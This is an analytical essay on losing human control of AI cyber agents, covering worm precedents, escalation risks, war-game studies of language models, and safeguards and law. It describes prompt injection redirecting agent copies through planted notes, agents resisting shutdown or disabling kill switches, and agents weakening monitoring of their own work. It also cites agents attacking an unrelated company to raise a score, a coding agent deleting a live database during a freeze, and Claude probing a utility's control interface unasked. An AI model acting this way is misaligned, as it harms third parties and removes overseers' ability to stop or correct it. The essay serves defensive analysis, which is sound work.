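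Welchia infected hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide, according to ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003). InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* reports that it disrupted the State Department's system for screening visa applicants. The worm was meant to patch the computers it entered, but Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*, which uses another name for Welchia, warned that it could install the patch improperly, leaving machines vulnerable and interfering with the real patch. The worm's author had programmed it to delete itself, but not until 2004, too late to prevent the damage it did in August 2003. Anyone who sent AI agents to repair other people's machines would run similar risks.

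Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, was a much more careful weapon. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, wanted to wreck the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. It also spread to roughly 100,000 computers, many of them in other countries, but did almost no damage to them because it was programmed to attack only when it found the particular industrial equipment used at Natanz. The main harm to its makers was that security companies analyzed the worm and published how it worked, including several zero-days.

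NotPetya did the most damage, which the US government put at about $10 billion. Western governments say Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software in June 2017. It looked like ransomware but made computers permanently unusable. It could spread abroad through the network of any multinational company with an office in Ukraine, and within hours it had crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It even reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Analysts still disagree about whether the attackers failed to foresee how far it would spread or didn't care.

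Operators can lose control of where a program spreads without losing control of what it does. Stuxnet spread too far, but a fixed check in its code still limited the harm. An AI agent might choose its targets more intelligently than any worm, but its operators would have to rely on its judgement instead of a rule they could read and test beforehand.

### Drift, sabotage and collision

The paper that introduced the term HACCA describes three ways operators could lose control of such a system. It could drift from its intended goal, an adversary could redirect it, or several agents could interact badly. The examples that follow are invented.

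AI researchers use the term "misalignment" for drift from the intended goal. Suppose an air force orders an agent to keep an enemy's supply network offline for a week.

1. The agent shuts the network down, and the enemy's staff restore it from backups.
2. The agent measures its progress by whether the network responds. The network is responding again, so the agent looks for the backups.
3. A commercial data centre holds them. The agent breaks in, can't tell which files are military, and disables the whole storage system.
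4. Six hospitals keep their patient records on the same system.

Every step improved the result the agent was measuring, so nothing in its records would look like a failure. The air force wanted a limited military effect but gave the agent a goal that left out the limits. OpenAI's agents similarly tried to improve their score by attacking a company that had nothing to do with their task.

An adversary can redirect an agent through prompt injection. An agent might run as many copies that leave notes for one another on the machines they have captured.

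1. A defender finds one of these machines. Instead of cleaning it, the defender adds a note in the same format, saying that the operators have changed the list of targets.
2. One copy reads the note and passes it on to the rest.
3. The new targets belong to a neutral country.
4. The operators still see a busy, healthy agent, until the neutral country complains.

Operators who had lost contact with their own agent might use the same method to regain control of it that an adversary would use to sabotage it. It is hard to build an agent that would accept such an intervention from its operators but reject one from an adversary, particularly if the agent runs for weeks without contact.

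Agents can also run into each other. Allies often don't tell each other where they are conducting cyber operations, so two allies might unknowingly send agents into the same enemy telephone network.

1. One agent changes an administrator's password to protect its access. This locks out the other agent, which treats the change as the work of a defender.
2. The second agent takes over several more machines as a reserve and resets their passwords.
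3. The first agent now treats this as a defender's response and does the same.
4. Within an hour, the two agents have locked out the telephone company's engineers and overloaded its equipment. Emergency calls stop working.
5. The enemy concludes that two countries have launched a coordinated attack on its civilians.

Neither agent malfunctioned, and neither government would have found the problem by testing its own agent alone.

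### Could a lost agent keep going?

An operator that pays for an agent's computing power can usually stop the agent by cutting off its access. To survive this, the agent would need the skills that a HACCA must have besides hacking: getting computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. It would also have to keep pursuing the same goal for months, although its goals are less firmly fixed than the behavior of a worm, which is set by its code. Meanwhile, its makers, who know it best, would be trying to reprogram it or shut it down.

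The same researchers think early HACCAs are unlikely to manage all this. An agent that could not cover its own costs would soon run out of computing power, probably before it did much damage. Its makers might also have given it a kill switch. In May 2017 a British researcher stopped most of the spread of the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the worm tried to contact before doing anything else. To keep running, a lost agent would have to lack such a switch or disable it. However, as the Just Security article points out, systems built to defeat an enemy's defences are the most likely to be able to resist shutdown.

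If some agents did become self-sustaining, the researchers expect that authorities could usually keep their numbers down, as they do with cybercriminals. Eradicating them would be harder because governments that distrust one another would have to cooperate. Criminals have kept large networks of hijacked computers running for years despite police action. A lost agent could become much more dangerous if AI needed few resources to keep learning after its initial training, or if officials in a weak or hostile state sheltered the agent in return for money. The researchers call these scenarios highly speculative.

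Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, are more alarmed. They argue that a catastrophe would not require superintelligence. By mid-2025, specialised AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of an attack, and the main missing piece was a reliable system to direct them. States would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these gives even a weak country leverage. A country that could not afford nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Fear of falling behind would also tempt each state to deploy its agents before testing them properly.

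Dubber and Lazar argue mainly by comparison with physical weapons. An armed robot that escapes human control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so the result resembles an industrial accident. A software agent could copy itself, spread parts of its model over machines in several countries and replace any parts that defenders removed, and defenders could never be certain they had found them all.

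Dubber and Lazar also respond to the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They argue that computer networks follow strict rules and are much easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could not adapt, but together they did more than $14 billion of damage. In response to the objection that a large model would be easy to notice, Dubber and Lazar point out that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without prompt detection. They also suggest that an agent could install its full model only on powerful idle machines.

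Dubber and Lazar's reply about size is rather weak. Stealing data uses a network for a short time, whereas running a large model occupies expensive chips for as long as it runs, and the owners of those chips have good reason to monitor their use. If the full model can run only on powerful idle machines, it can be hidden in far fewer places. Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model between distant machines would make it slower and less stealthy, but they expect engineers to overcome this within a few years. Smaller models with the same abilities would also help their case.

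The cyber dead hand has the same problem as any secret deterrent. A state can't prove it can switch off a rival's power grid without showing the rival where to look for the intruder. But NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so an agent wouldn't have to survive for months to cause a catastrophe.

### From flash crash to "flash war"

Interacting programs can do a lot of damage in minutes, as they did in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. At 2.32 p.m. an investment company began to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each minute its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts but did not want to keep them, so they sold them on, largely to one another. This increased trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and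 the company's program responded by selling faster.

A simplified version shows why this can run away. Let V be the number of contracts traded in a minute and B the trading that would have happened anyway, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands h times. Then

V(next minute) = B + 0.09 × h × V(this minute)

If h is 5, each contract traded leads to 0.45 more in the next minute, and volume settles at about 1.8 times B. If h is 12, each contract leads to 1.08 more, and volume grows without limit. (These values of h are invented.) Richardson's arms race also settles only if each round of reactions is smaller than the last.

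The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2.45 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. A rule like this, which is fixed in advance and halts an automated system when a measured limit is crossed, is called a circuit breaker. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell, buyers returned and the price began to recover. Some individual shares went on falling for several minutes and briefly traded at one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Nobody could have understood the crash in five seconds. The pause worked because it interrupted the programs' reactions to one another. (US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with making things worse that day by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.)

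Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has warned that military systems could produce a "flash war", much as trading algorithms can produce a flash crash. For example, one country's agent might detect an intrusion and strike back at the apparent source. The other country's agent then classifies the strike as an unprovoked attack and responds more strongly. Repeated retaliation could seriously damage both countries before either government has met to discuss it. No outside authority can pause both sides for five seconds, as a financial exchange can pause trading.

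The comparison with trading programs works best for actions that agents can take immediately, such as blocking traffic or locking accounts, and less well for breaking into new systems. Even GPT-6.2 Astra needed hours to get through the undefended Zero Energy network, which leaves people time to intervene. An agent could strike back within seconds only if it had broken into the target beforehand. The comparison is also limited because trading programs react to a price everybody can see, whereas an agent that retaliates at once may be wrong about who attacked.

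In other ways a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, but no similar force calms a conflict. Exchanges can cancel trades, but nobody can undo the theft of a secret or recover a lost file that has no backup. A flash war is therefore most plausible between states that have already planted agents in each other's networks and authorised them to act without asking for approval. Governments can avoid this by withholding that authorisation, even if they keep their access to the networks.

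### From a network intrusion to a nuclear crisis

In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows more severe although no side decided that it should. The worst case would be a cyber operation that led to nuclear war. This could happen because some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A satellite that carries messages for ordinary army units, for example, may also carry nuclear orders or warnings of a missile attack. The path might run as follows:

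1. During a crisis, one state sends an agent to disrupt its rival's conventional forces by disabling a communications network.
2. The same network supports the rival's nuclear forces. The attacker doesn't know this, or the agent spreads further than planned.
3. The rival's officers find an intruder in their nuclear communications, or lose contact with part of their warning system. They can't tell whether this is a mistake or preparation for a first strike.
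4. Missiles could arrive within half an hour, so the rival can't investigate for long. It puts its nuclear forces on alert so as not to lose them on the ground.
5. The attacker sees the alert and fears that it is about to be struck.

Nuclear systems have security flaws. In the 1990s, a weakness in American defences could reportedly have let outsiders send launch orders to missile submarines in the Atlantic. Senior American commanders have described the current cyber threat to their nuclear command as fairly minimal, largely because much of the equipment is old and barely connected to other systems. Its replacements will be faster and share more data with conventional forces, which will remove some of that protection.

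AI agents would add to the danger by making attacks on military systems cheaper and therefore more frequent. Nobody knows how likely an operation is to set off such a crisis, but if the chance were one in 100,000, a hundred operations a year would carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 would carry a risk of nearly 10%. Each operation may also be riskier with agents, because their operators understand less well how they fail. States that know little about a rival's nuclear networks are more likely to hit one by mistake, and criminals have little reason to learn about them.

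Undetected intrusions can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win, and neither would have much reason to back down.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

Hacking between rival states has rarely led to serious escalation, and human control over the operations is only one reason. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage in many countries, yet no state treated it as grounds for war. Retaliating with missiles would have harmed the victims far more than the attack had. Governments have also usually had time to talk, and cyberattacks are a poor way to threaten a rival openly because they depend on secrecy and their effects are hard to predict.

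States have also tended to save their most disruptive attacks for wars they had already decided to fight. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems belonging to the American company Viasat about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The cyberattack did not cause the invasion or noticeably widen the war.

The losses a war would bring will restrain governments just as much when agents carry out the attacks. The other reasons for restraint are less reliable. No one can tell an agent to stop when it is out of contact, and a faster conflict leaves less time to talk. Hotlines also depend on political relations. The United States and Russia extended theirs to cover cyber incidents in 2013, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said a hotline set up to defuse crises was not in use.

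The record is good evidence that ordinary spying and theft will not start a war merely because agents do the work. It is much weaker evidence about intrusions into nuclear-related systems during a crisis, because few or no cases are publicly known. The paper on HACCAs similarly expects deliberate escalation to remain unlikely but accidents to become more likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

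Language models could also affect a crisis by advising the people in charge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the officials making those decisions may still ask a model what an intrusion means and how they could respond.

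*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an influential early experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Five language models made decisions for simulated countries while another model worked out the consequences. The countries could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence, although they chose peaceful actions more often.

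Jensen and colleagues tested newer models on 151 short scenarios written by experts. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to choose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was deciding, asked eight models each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

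Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' policies.

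The test was limited because each scenario was a single question, with no chance to negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues also didn't ask human experts to answer the same questions, so they can't say whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let crises develop over many turns. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

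| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The study also included only 21 games, and no people played them for comparison.

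These results look much worse than those of Jensen and colleagues, partly because a game offers many chances to go nuclear. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, the highest rate in Jensen's test, it would use them at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games. That is still far below what Payne found. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, whereas Jensen's gave advice and had no stake in the outcome. The model versions also differed, and the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen's test. The way people set up a model may therefore affect its advice as much as their choice of model. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also finds large differences between models in earlier war games, and does not claim that models behave as states do.

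Payne's games are most relevant to loss of control because they included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, and only that model was told it was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated its chosen action, which was a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

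## Which technical limits could keep people in charge?

Some limits on AI agents exist without anyone designing them. Agents need computing power, fail at long tasks, run into unfamiliar equipment, and cannot easily reach machines that aren't connected to a network. Designers add other limits, such as requiring a person to approve certain actions. The undesigned limits are mostly weakening, so human control will increasingly depend on the ones designers add.

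### Limits that come from nature and cost

An agent stops when its computing power runs out. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing produced a roughly equal improvement in performance, with no sign of levelling off. Extra progress therefore gets expensive, but a full attempt at one of these ranges can cost less than $100. Computing power still limits very large operations, and whoever supplies it can cut it off. But the big cloud companies mainly check that a customer can pay, and a group that owns its chips does not need a supplier.

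Unreliability on long tasks limits agents much less than it used to. Dotterrer and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which agents succeeded on simulated networks but found nothing on live company networks. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's live network. Judgement seems to be improving more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. An agent that is good at breaking in but poor at judging when to stop is harder to control, so this weakness offers little reassurance.

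Differences between targets protect industrial equipment in particular, because every plant is set up differently. A break-in at a Mexican water utility in January 2026 suggests that this protection is weakening too. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker used Claude for most of the technical work. According to WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), Claude wrote a 17,000-line program and identified a control interface for the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, although nobody had asked it to look for one. It then tried likely passwords. The attack failed because none of them worked, not because the equipment was unfamiliar.

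The attacker could not have tried any passwords if the interface had been unreachable from the office network. Physical separation is probably the most durable of these limits, but malware can still get across it. Stuxnet is thought to have entered Natanz on a USB drive. An AI agent that entered the same way would also need a machine inside that could run its model. Owners also weaken the separation when they connect old equipment for remote maintenance.

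### Bounds on targets and duration

Even where these limits hold, they only slow or stop an agent and do not give a person the decision. The simplest way for designers to give people that decision is to list what the agent may do alone. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) proposes such a list for industrial plants. Each entry names the equipment an action touches, its benefit and side effects, who must approve it, how long it may last, how to reverse it and what to record. Recording more traffic at one named gateway for 30 minutes is specific enough to list, but "block suspicious traffic" is not, because the agent would have to decide which traffic to block, where and for how long.

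A separate program has to enforce the list, because agents do not reliably follow instructions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The platform recovered the data from a snapshot. Its owner then made the platform separate test data from live data automatically, which works whether or not an agent obeys.

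Dotterrer and colleagues also point to the "Agents Rule of Two", a guideline against letting one agent see private data, read untrusted text and take consequential actions all at once. An agent that investigates a break-in normally needs to do all three, so a hospital following the guideline would have to divide the work among several agents and accept some delay at each handover.

An operator can limit how long an agent can run by giving it permission that expires unless somebody renews it. An agent with a six-hour permission can run for at most six more hours after it loses contact.

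Checking an action against a list takes a fraction of a second, but when an attack involves something the list leaves out, the agent has to wait for a person. An expiring permission can also stop an agent mid-operation because its link has failed. Bounds fail if the list is out of date, or if a permitted target turns out to serve another purpose, as when a data centre also holds hospital records. They are even weaker for attacking agents. A hospital can enforce bounds through its own access controls, but an attacker does not run the victim's network, so the bounds have to be built into the agent, as Stuxnet's check for the Natanz equipment was.

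### Approval for actions that nobody can undo

People cannot approve everything an agent does, but they may be able to approve the actions that nobody can reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defensive agent that can isolate an email or cut off a login session on its own but needs permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. The agent must write a script to reverse each action it proposes. It also tests each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network to check, for example, whether the measure would cut off a server that everything else depends on. These tests take time, and they can miss problems if the copy differs from the real network.

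Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how long it takes to undo. Ghanem would let an agent act alone only if the organisation can tolerate that delay. Technicians can reconnect a hospital network, but patients may be harmed in the meantime. A hospital could therefore let its agent isolate a laptop on its own but leave disconnecting the hospital network to a person.

1. At 2.10 a.m. a laptop on a ward starts renaming thousands of files, as ransomware does. The agent looks for a second, independent sign and finds a login from an unfamiliar country. It isolates the laptop. If it is wrong, a nurse has to borrow another one.
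2. At 2.14 the renaming starts on two servers. The agent drafts an order to disconnect the whole network, including patient records and laboratory results, and calls the engineer on duty.
3. While it waits, the agent takes smaller steps from its list, such as locking the account that the laptop used.
4. The engineer sees the exact command, the evidence and the services that would stop. Approval would cover only this command and would expire after ten minutes.
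5. The engineer checks the maintenance calendar. If colleagues are moving files to new servers that night, the engineer refuses. If not, the engineer approves, and the wards switch to paper.
6. If nobody answers, the agent calls a second person. The hospital has to decide beforehand what happens if that person doesn't answer either.

An agent needs a calendar of planned changes because ordinary maintenance can look like an attack. *SecODD* (2026) describes a case in which an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and cuts off a service that customers are using. It recommends requiring two independent signs of an attack and reducing the agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes approvals that expire and are each tied to one exact command, so that an agent cannot reuse them for another.

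A short calculation shows why the laptop and the network need different rules. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the damage from a false disconnection, and W the extra damage from waiting for a person. Acting at once costs F if the alarm is false, and waiting costs W if it is real. The agent should therefore act alone only if pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F/(F + W)

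With invented costs, this gives:

| Action | F | W | Act alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Disconnect the hospital network | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| The same, if waiting does ten times the damage | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The calculation assumes that the agent estimates p well and that the person always decides correctly. Li and Zhu would also have people handle suspected break-ins to mission-critical systems. They note that isolating a machine at once may reveal to the intruder that somebody has noticed, a risk the formula omits.

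### When approval becomes a formality

The engineer in the example gets one request in a night. If requests came every minute, approval would be a much weaker check, partly because of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that a system had failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the bias affected experts as well as beginners and that training did little to prevent it.

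Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from its coding agent. The experimenters replaced one of each tester's commands with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this to 89.6%, because they caught only six commands that the check missed.

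Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer who defends a hospital's network. Real users approve 97% of requests, but that proves little because most requests are probably harmless. Their 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude presents for approval is more informative. Some rejections may have nothing to do with safety, but users evidently read the plans. This is a good argument for asking people fewer, larger questions.

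More requests can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The system had to decide which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer and which to allow automatically:

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer gets everything |
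|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result follows from the assumption about tiredness, and Turan did not fit the curve to data from real people. But Anthropic's testers got worse as requests piled up, so the assumption is at least plausible.

A tired reviewer is hard to spot. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace their overseers, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before anything fails. Hospitals could counter it by asking engineers for their own judgement before showing them the agent's. Ghanem reports that this has reduced over-reliance in experiments. Hospitals could also mix in test requests that the engineers should refuse. Both remedies take time, which reviewers were already short of. There is also some evidence that people adapt. *The 2026 Singapore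 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

A second AI model can replace a tired human reviewer, but this helps much less if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose the agent gets 10% of cases wrong and the checker misses errors in 10% of cases. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on 1% of cases. Now suppose that one case in five is hard, and that each model fails on half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each still fails 10% of the time, but both now fail on 5% of cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). Ghanem argues that models with similar training probably share blind spots, and prefers rule-based checks or mathematical proofs where they exist.

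Dotterrer and colleagues place such problems in a larger loop, the control deficit. Agents are unreliable and hard to understand, so operators distrust them. Organisations therefore delay using them, so officials get too little experience to write good rules. Without such rules, the technology reaches opponents as easily as defenders. Those opponents then push defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original faults, and people end up supervising machines they don't understand and have no time to question.

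This loop is the judgement of four experts at a US Army institute after three months of weekly discussions, and they did not measure any of its links. Anthropic's data contradicts the loop's step about distrust. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the company's command-line tool had written rules that let some commands run without asking, so they seem to trust agents too readily. But excessive trust would also put agents into service too early. If the loop is roughly right, a better approval screen will not help much on its own, because it does not reduce the pressure from opponents.

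### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker needs no human attention until it trips. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes one that hands a problem to a person after an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, repeatedly requests forbidden actions or makes a change that does not help. It describes runaway loops as the most likely harm in practice because they require no attacker. Anthropic's automatic check similarly makes the agent go back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

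A breaker barely slows the defence until it trips, after which the defence runs at a human pace. The limit is hard to set because a malfunction can look like an emergency. If a breaker stops the hospital's agent after it has isolated ten machines in an hour, a faulty agent will disconnect ten machines instead of a thousand. But a real worm that reaches an eleventh machine will spread unopposed until somebody responds. An intruder could also trip the breaker on purpose by causing false alarms. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair may leave a server unusable, so designers have to specify a safe stopping state. A hospital's breaker also stops only the hospital's agent, whereas the Chicago exchange's pause in 2010 stopped every trader in the contract.

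### Why a shutdown mechanism is itself a target

A shutdown mechanism has to work when the other safeguards have failed. Ghanem therefore wants it outside the system it stops, since an intruder who has corrupted an agent may also have corrupted its internal checks. This is feasible for a defensive agent on its owner's machines because prepared staff can shut it down quickly, though the owner then loses the agent's protection.

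That makes the switch valuable to an opponent, who could trip it to disarm the defender just before an attack, or disable it to redirect the agent without interruption. People tried both with WannaCry's kill switch. Within days of the researcher tripping it, others were flooding its web address with traffic, apparently to knock it offline and let the worm spread again. Agents have also sometimes weakened the monitoring of their own work, so designers can't assume that an agent will leave its off switch alone.

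An attacking agent that has no link to its operators is much harder to stop. The researchers who introduced the term HACCA suggest a hidden trigger that only the operator knows, or a component that destroys the agent when it detects tampering. A hidden trigger would have to reach an agent in an unknown place without revealing who sent it. Automatic self-destruction would sometimes end an operation for no reason. The researchers would accept that, because a captured or runaway agent could do far more harm than a failed mission, but a government losing a war might not. The researchers also describe much of the necessary technology as immature.

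### Logs and manual fallback

After an agent acts, people need a record they can trust. In one common kind of tamper-resistant log, each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the code computed from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The agent can add entries but not edit them, and a copy goes to a machine it can't reach. For agents that repair networks unattended, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) also calls for a record of every reversal and regular audits of repeated actions.

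Logging barely slows an operation, but it can prevent harm only if somebody reads the log in time. Hugging Face's software produced warnings for a whole weekend before anyone connected them. An attacking state also has reason to dislike logs, because an opponent who captured one would learn its targets and methods. Just Security still recommends tamper-proof logs for any AI operations that companies carry out for the US government.

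Manual fallback lets people run an essential service without computers. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand at the substations. A hospital can fall back on paper charts, printed medicine lists and telephones. Chin and colleagues count sufficient capacity among the requirements of control, and a hospital that can care for fifty patients on paper may not be able to do so for five hundred.

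Being ready to work on paper speeds up the defence, even though paper itself is slow. If that readiness reduced the damage of a false disconnection from 500 to 100, the threshold for disconnecting the network without asking would fall from 83% to 50%, and an engineer could approve the order with less hesitation.

Manual fallback fails mainly because people are out of practice. Ghanem cites Lisanne Bainbridge's four-decade-old observation that as automation becomes more reliable, people are less practised when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight requires. Regular drills would help, but they take staff away from other work, and some equipment, such as a scanner, has no manual version.

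### Limits that only one side adopts

An organisation has good reason to keep a limit that protects it from its own agents, whatever its rivals do. Logs, narrow targets and manual fallback barely slow its defence, and a hospital would want them even if no attacker used AI. Human approval is less likely to last, because waiting for it does more damage as attackers get faster. In the earlier calculation, when waiting did ten times the damage, the threshold for disconnecting the network without approval fell from 83% to 33%. A hospital that still required approval would suffer more damage in every real attack, and its managers might well drop the requirement after a single serious one.

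Limits on attacking agents are even less likely to last. A state that requires human approval for its agents' attacks gives up speed, and it can't check whether its rival requires approval too. Most of the harm from its agents' mistakes also falls on others. If an air force's agent disables a data centre that serves six hospitals, the patients suffer, but the air force may count only its own losses when it estimates F. It will then let its agents act without approval more often than it would if it bore all the damage itself.

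## What can laws, norms and treaties do?

In wartime, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. An air force that didn't consider harm to hospital patients when planning an attack would be breaking this law. The rules apply to any technology, but it is harder to work out what they require of an AI agent, and harder still to enforce them.

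### The law of armed conflict

The *Tallinn Manual* is the most detailed attempt to apply this law to computers. About twenty experts wrote it between 2009 and 2012 at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and a second edition, published in 2017, also covers operations outside war. The manual contains only the experts' own views and is not legally binding, though people often call it NATO's manual.

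The experts defined a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. If an agent wrecked a power station's generators, that would clearly qualify, but deleting a bank's records might not, because most of the experts did not count data as an object. They protected hospitals' data under a separate rule. Spying does not qualify, and most cyber operations between rival states are spying or happen in peacetime.

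The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that when a weapon picks its own targets, commanders cannot know in advance what it will strike. The law therefore requires them to judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere it operates and for as long as it stays active. They can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The ICRC adds that a weapon may be unlawful in itself if it changes after activation in ways its user cannot predict.

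The paper is about physical weapons, but its reasoning would also greatly restrict cyber agents. A commander could probably foresee what an agent would do to six named servers in an hour, but nobody could foresee everything it might do in a week if ordered to keep an enemy's supply network offline. The researchers who introduced the term HACCA suggest that some operations may be indiscriminate, and so unlawful, simply because the operator is too likely to lose control.

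States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons before using them. The United States has not joined, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. A review of an AI agent would quickly go out of date if the agent's owner replaced the underlying model every few months.

### Norms for peacetime

Outside war, states have a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other countries from their territory. They also have voluntary norms. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a UN research paper, traces these norms to a Russian resolution of 1998 and a series of small expert groups that met in private. Five groups worked between 2004 and 2017, and two failed to agree on a report.

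In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed eleven norms for states, including not damaging one another's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting attackers use their territory. Hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine that December, and the NotPetya malware attack followed in 2017. The norms did not prevent either attack, but they gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they blamed Russia.

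AI agents expose a gap in the wording of these norms. The norm on critical infrastructure covers *intentional* damage, and the one on territory covers what a state *knowingly* allows. A state whose agent shut down a foreign hospital by accident could argue that it had broken neither. The HACCA researchers therefore want states to decide whether a government should answer for such damage even if it could not have foreseen it.

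### Who answers for an agent's act?

Under international law, states are responsible for what their armed forces and agencies do, even when those bodies exceed their orders. A state therefore could not excuse an attack by blaming its AI agent. But it is responsible for a private group's actions only if it directs or controls the group, which gives states a reason to work through criminals and volunteers whose links to them are hard to prove.

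Individual volunteers raise a different problem. Civilians are safe from direct attack in war unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and many have joined cyber conflicts. Within weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022, about 300,000 people subscribed to the channel that gave the IT Army of Ukraine its targets. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, compare three such volunteers:

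- One writes an attack script with a chatbot's help and runs it.
- Another approves each step that an agent proposes.
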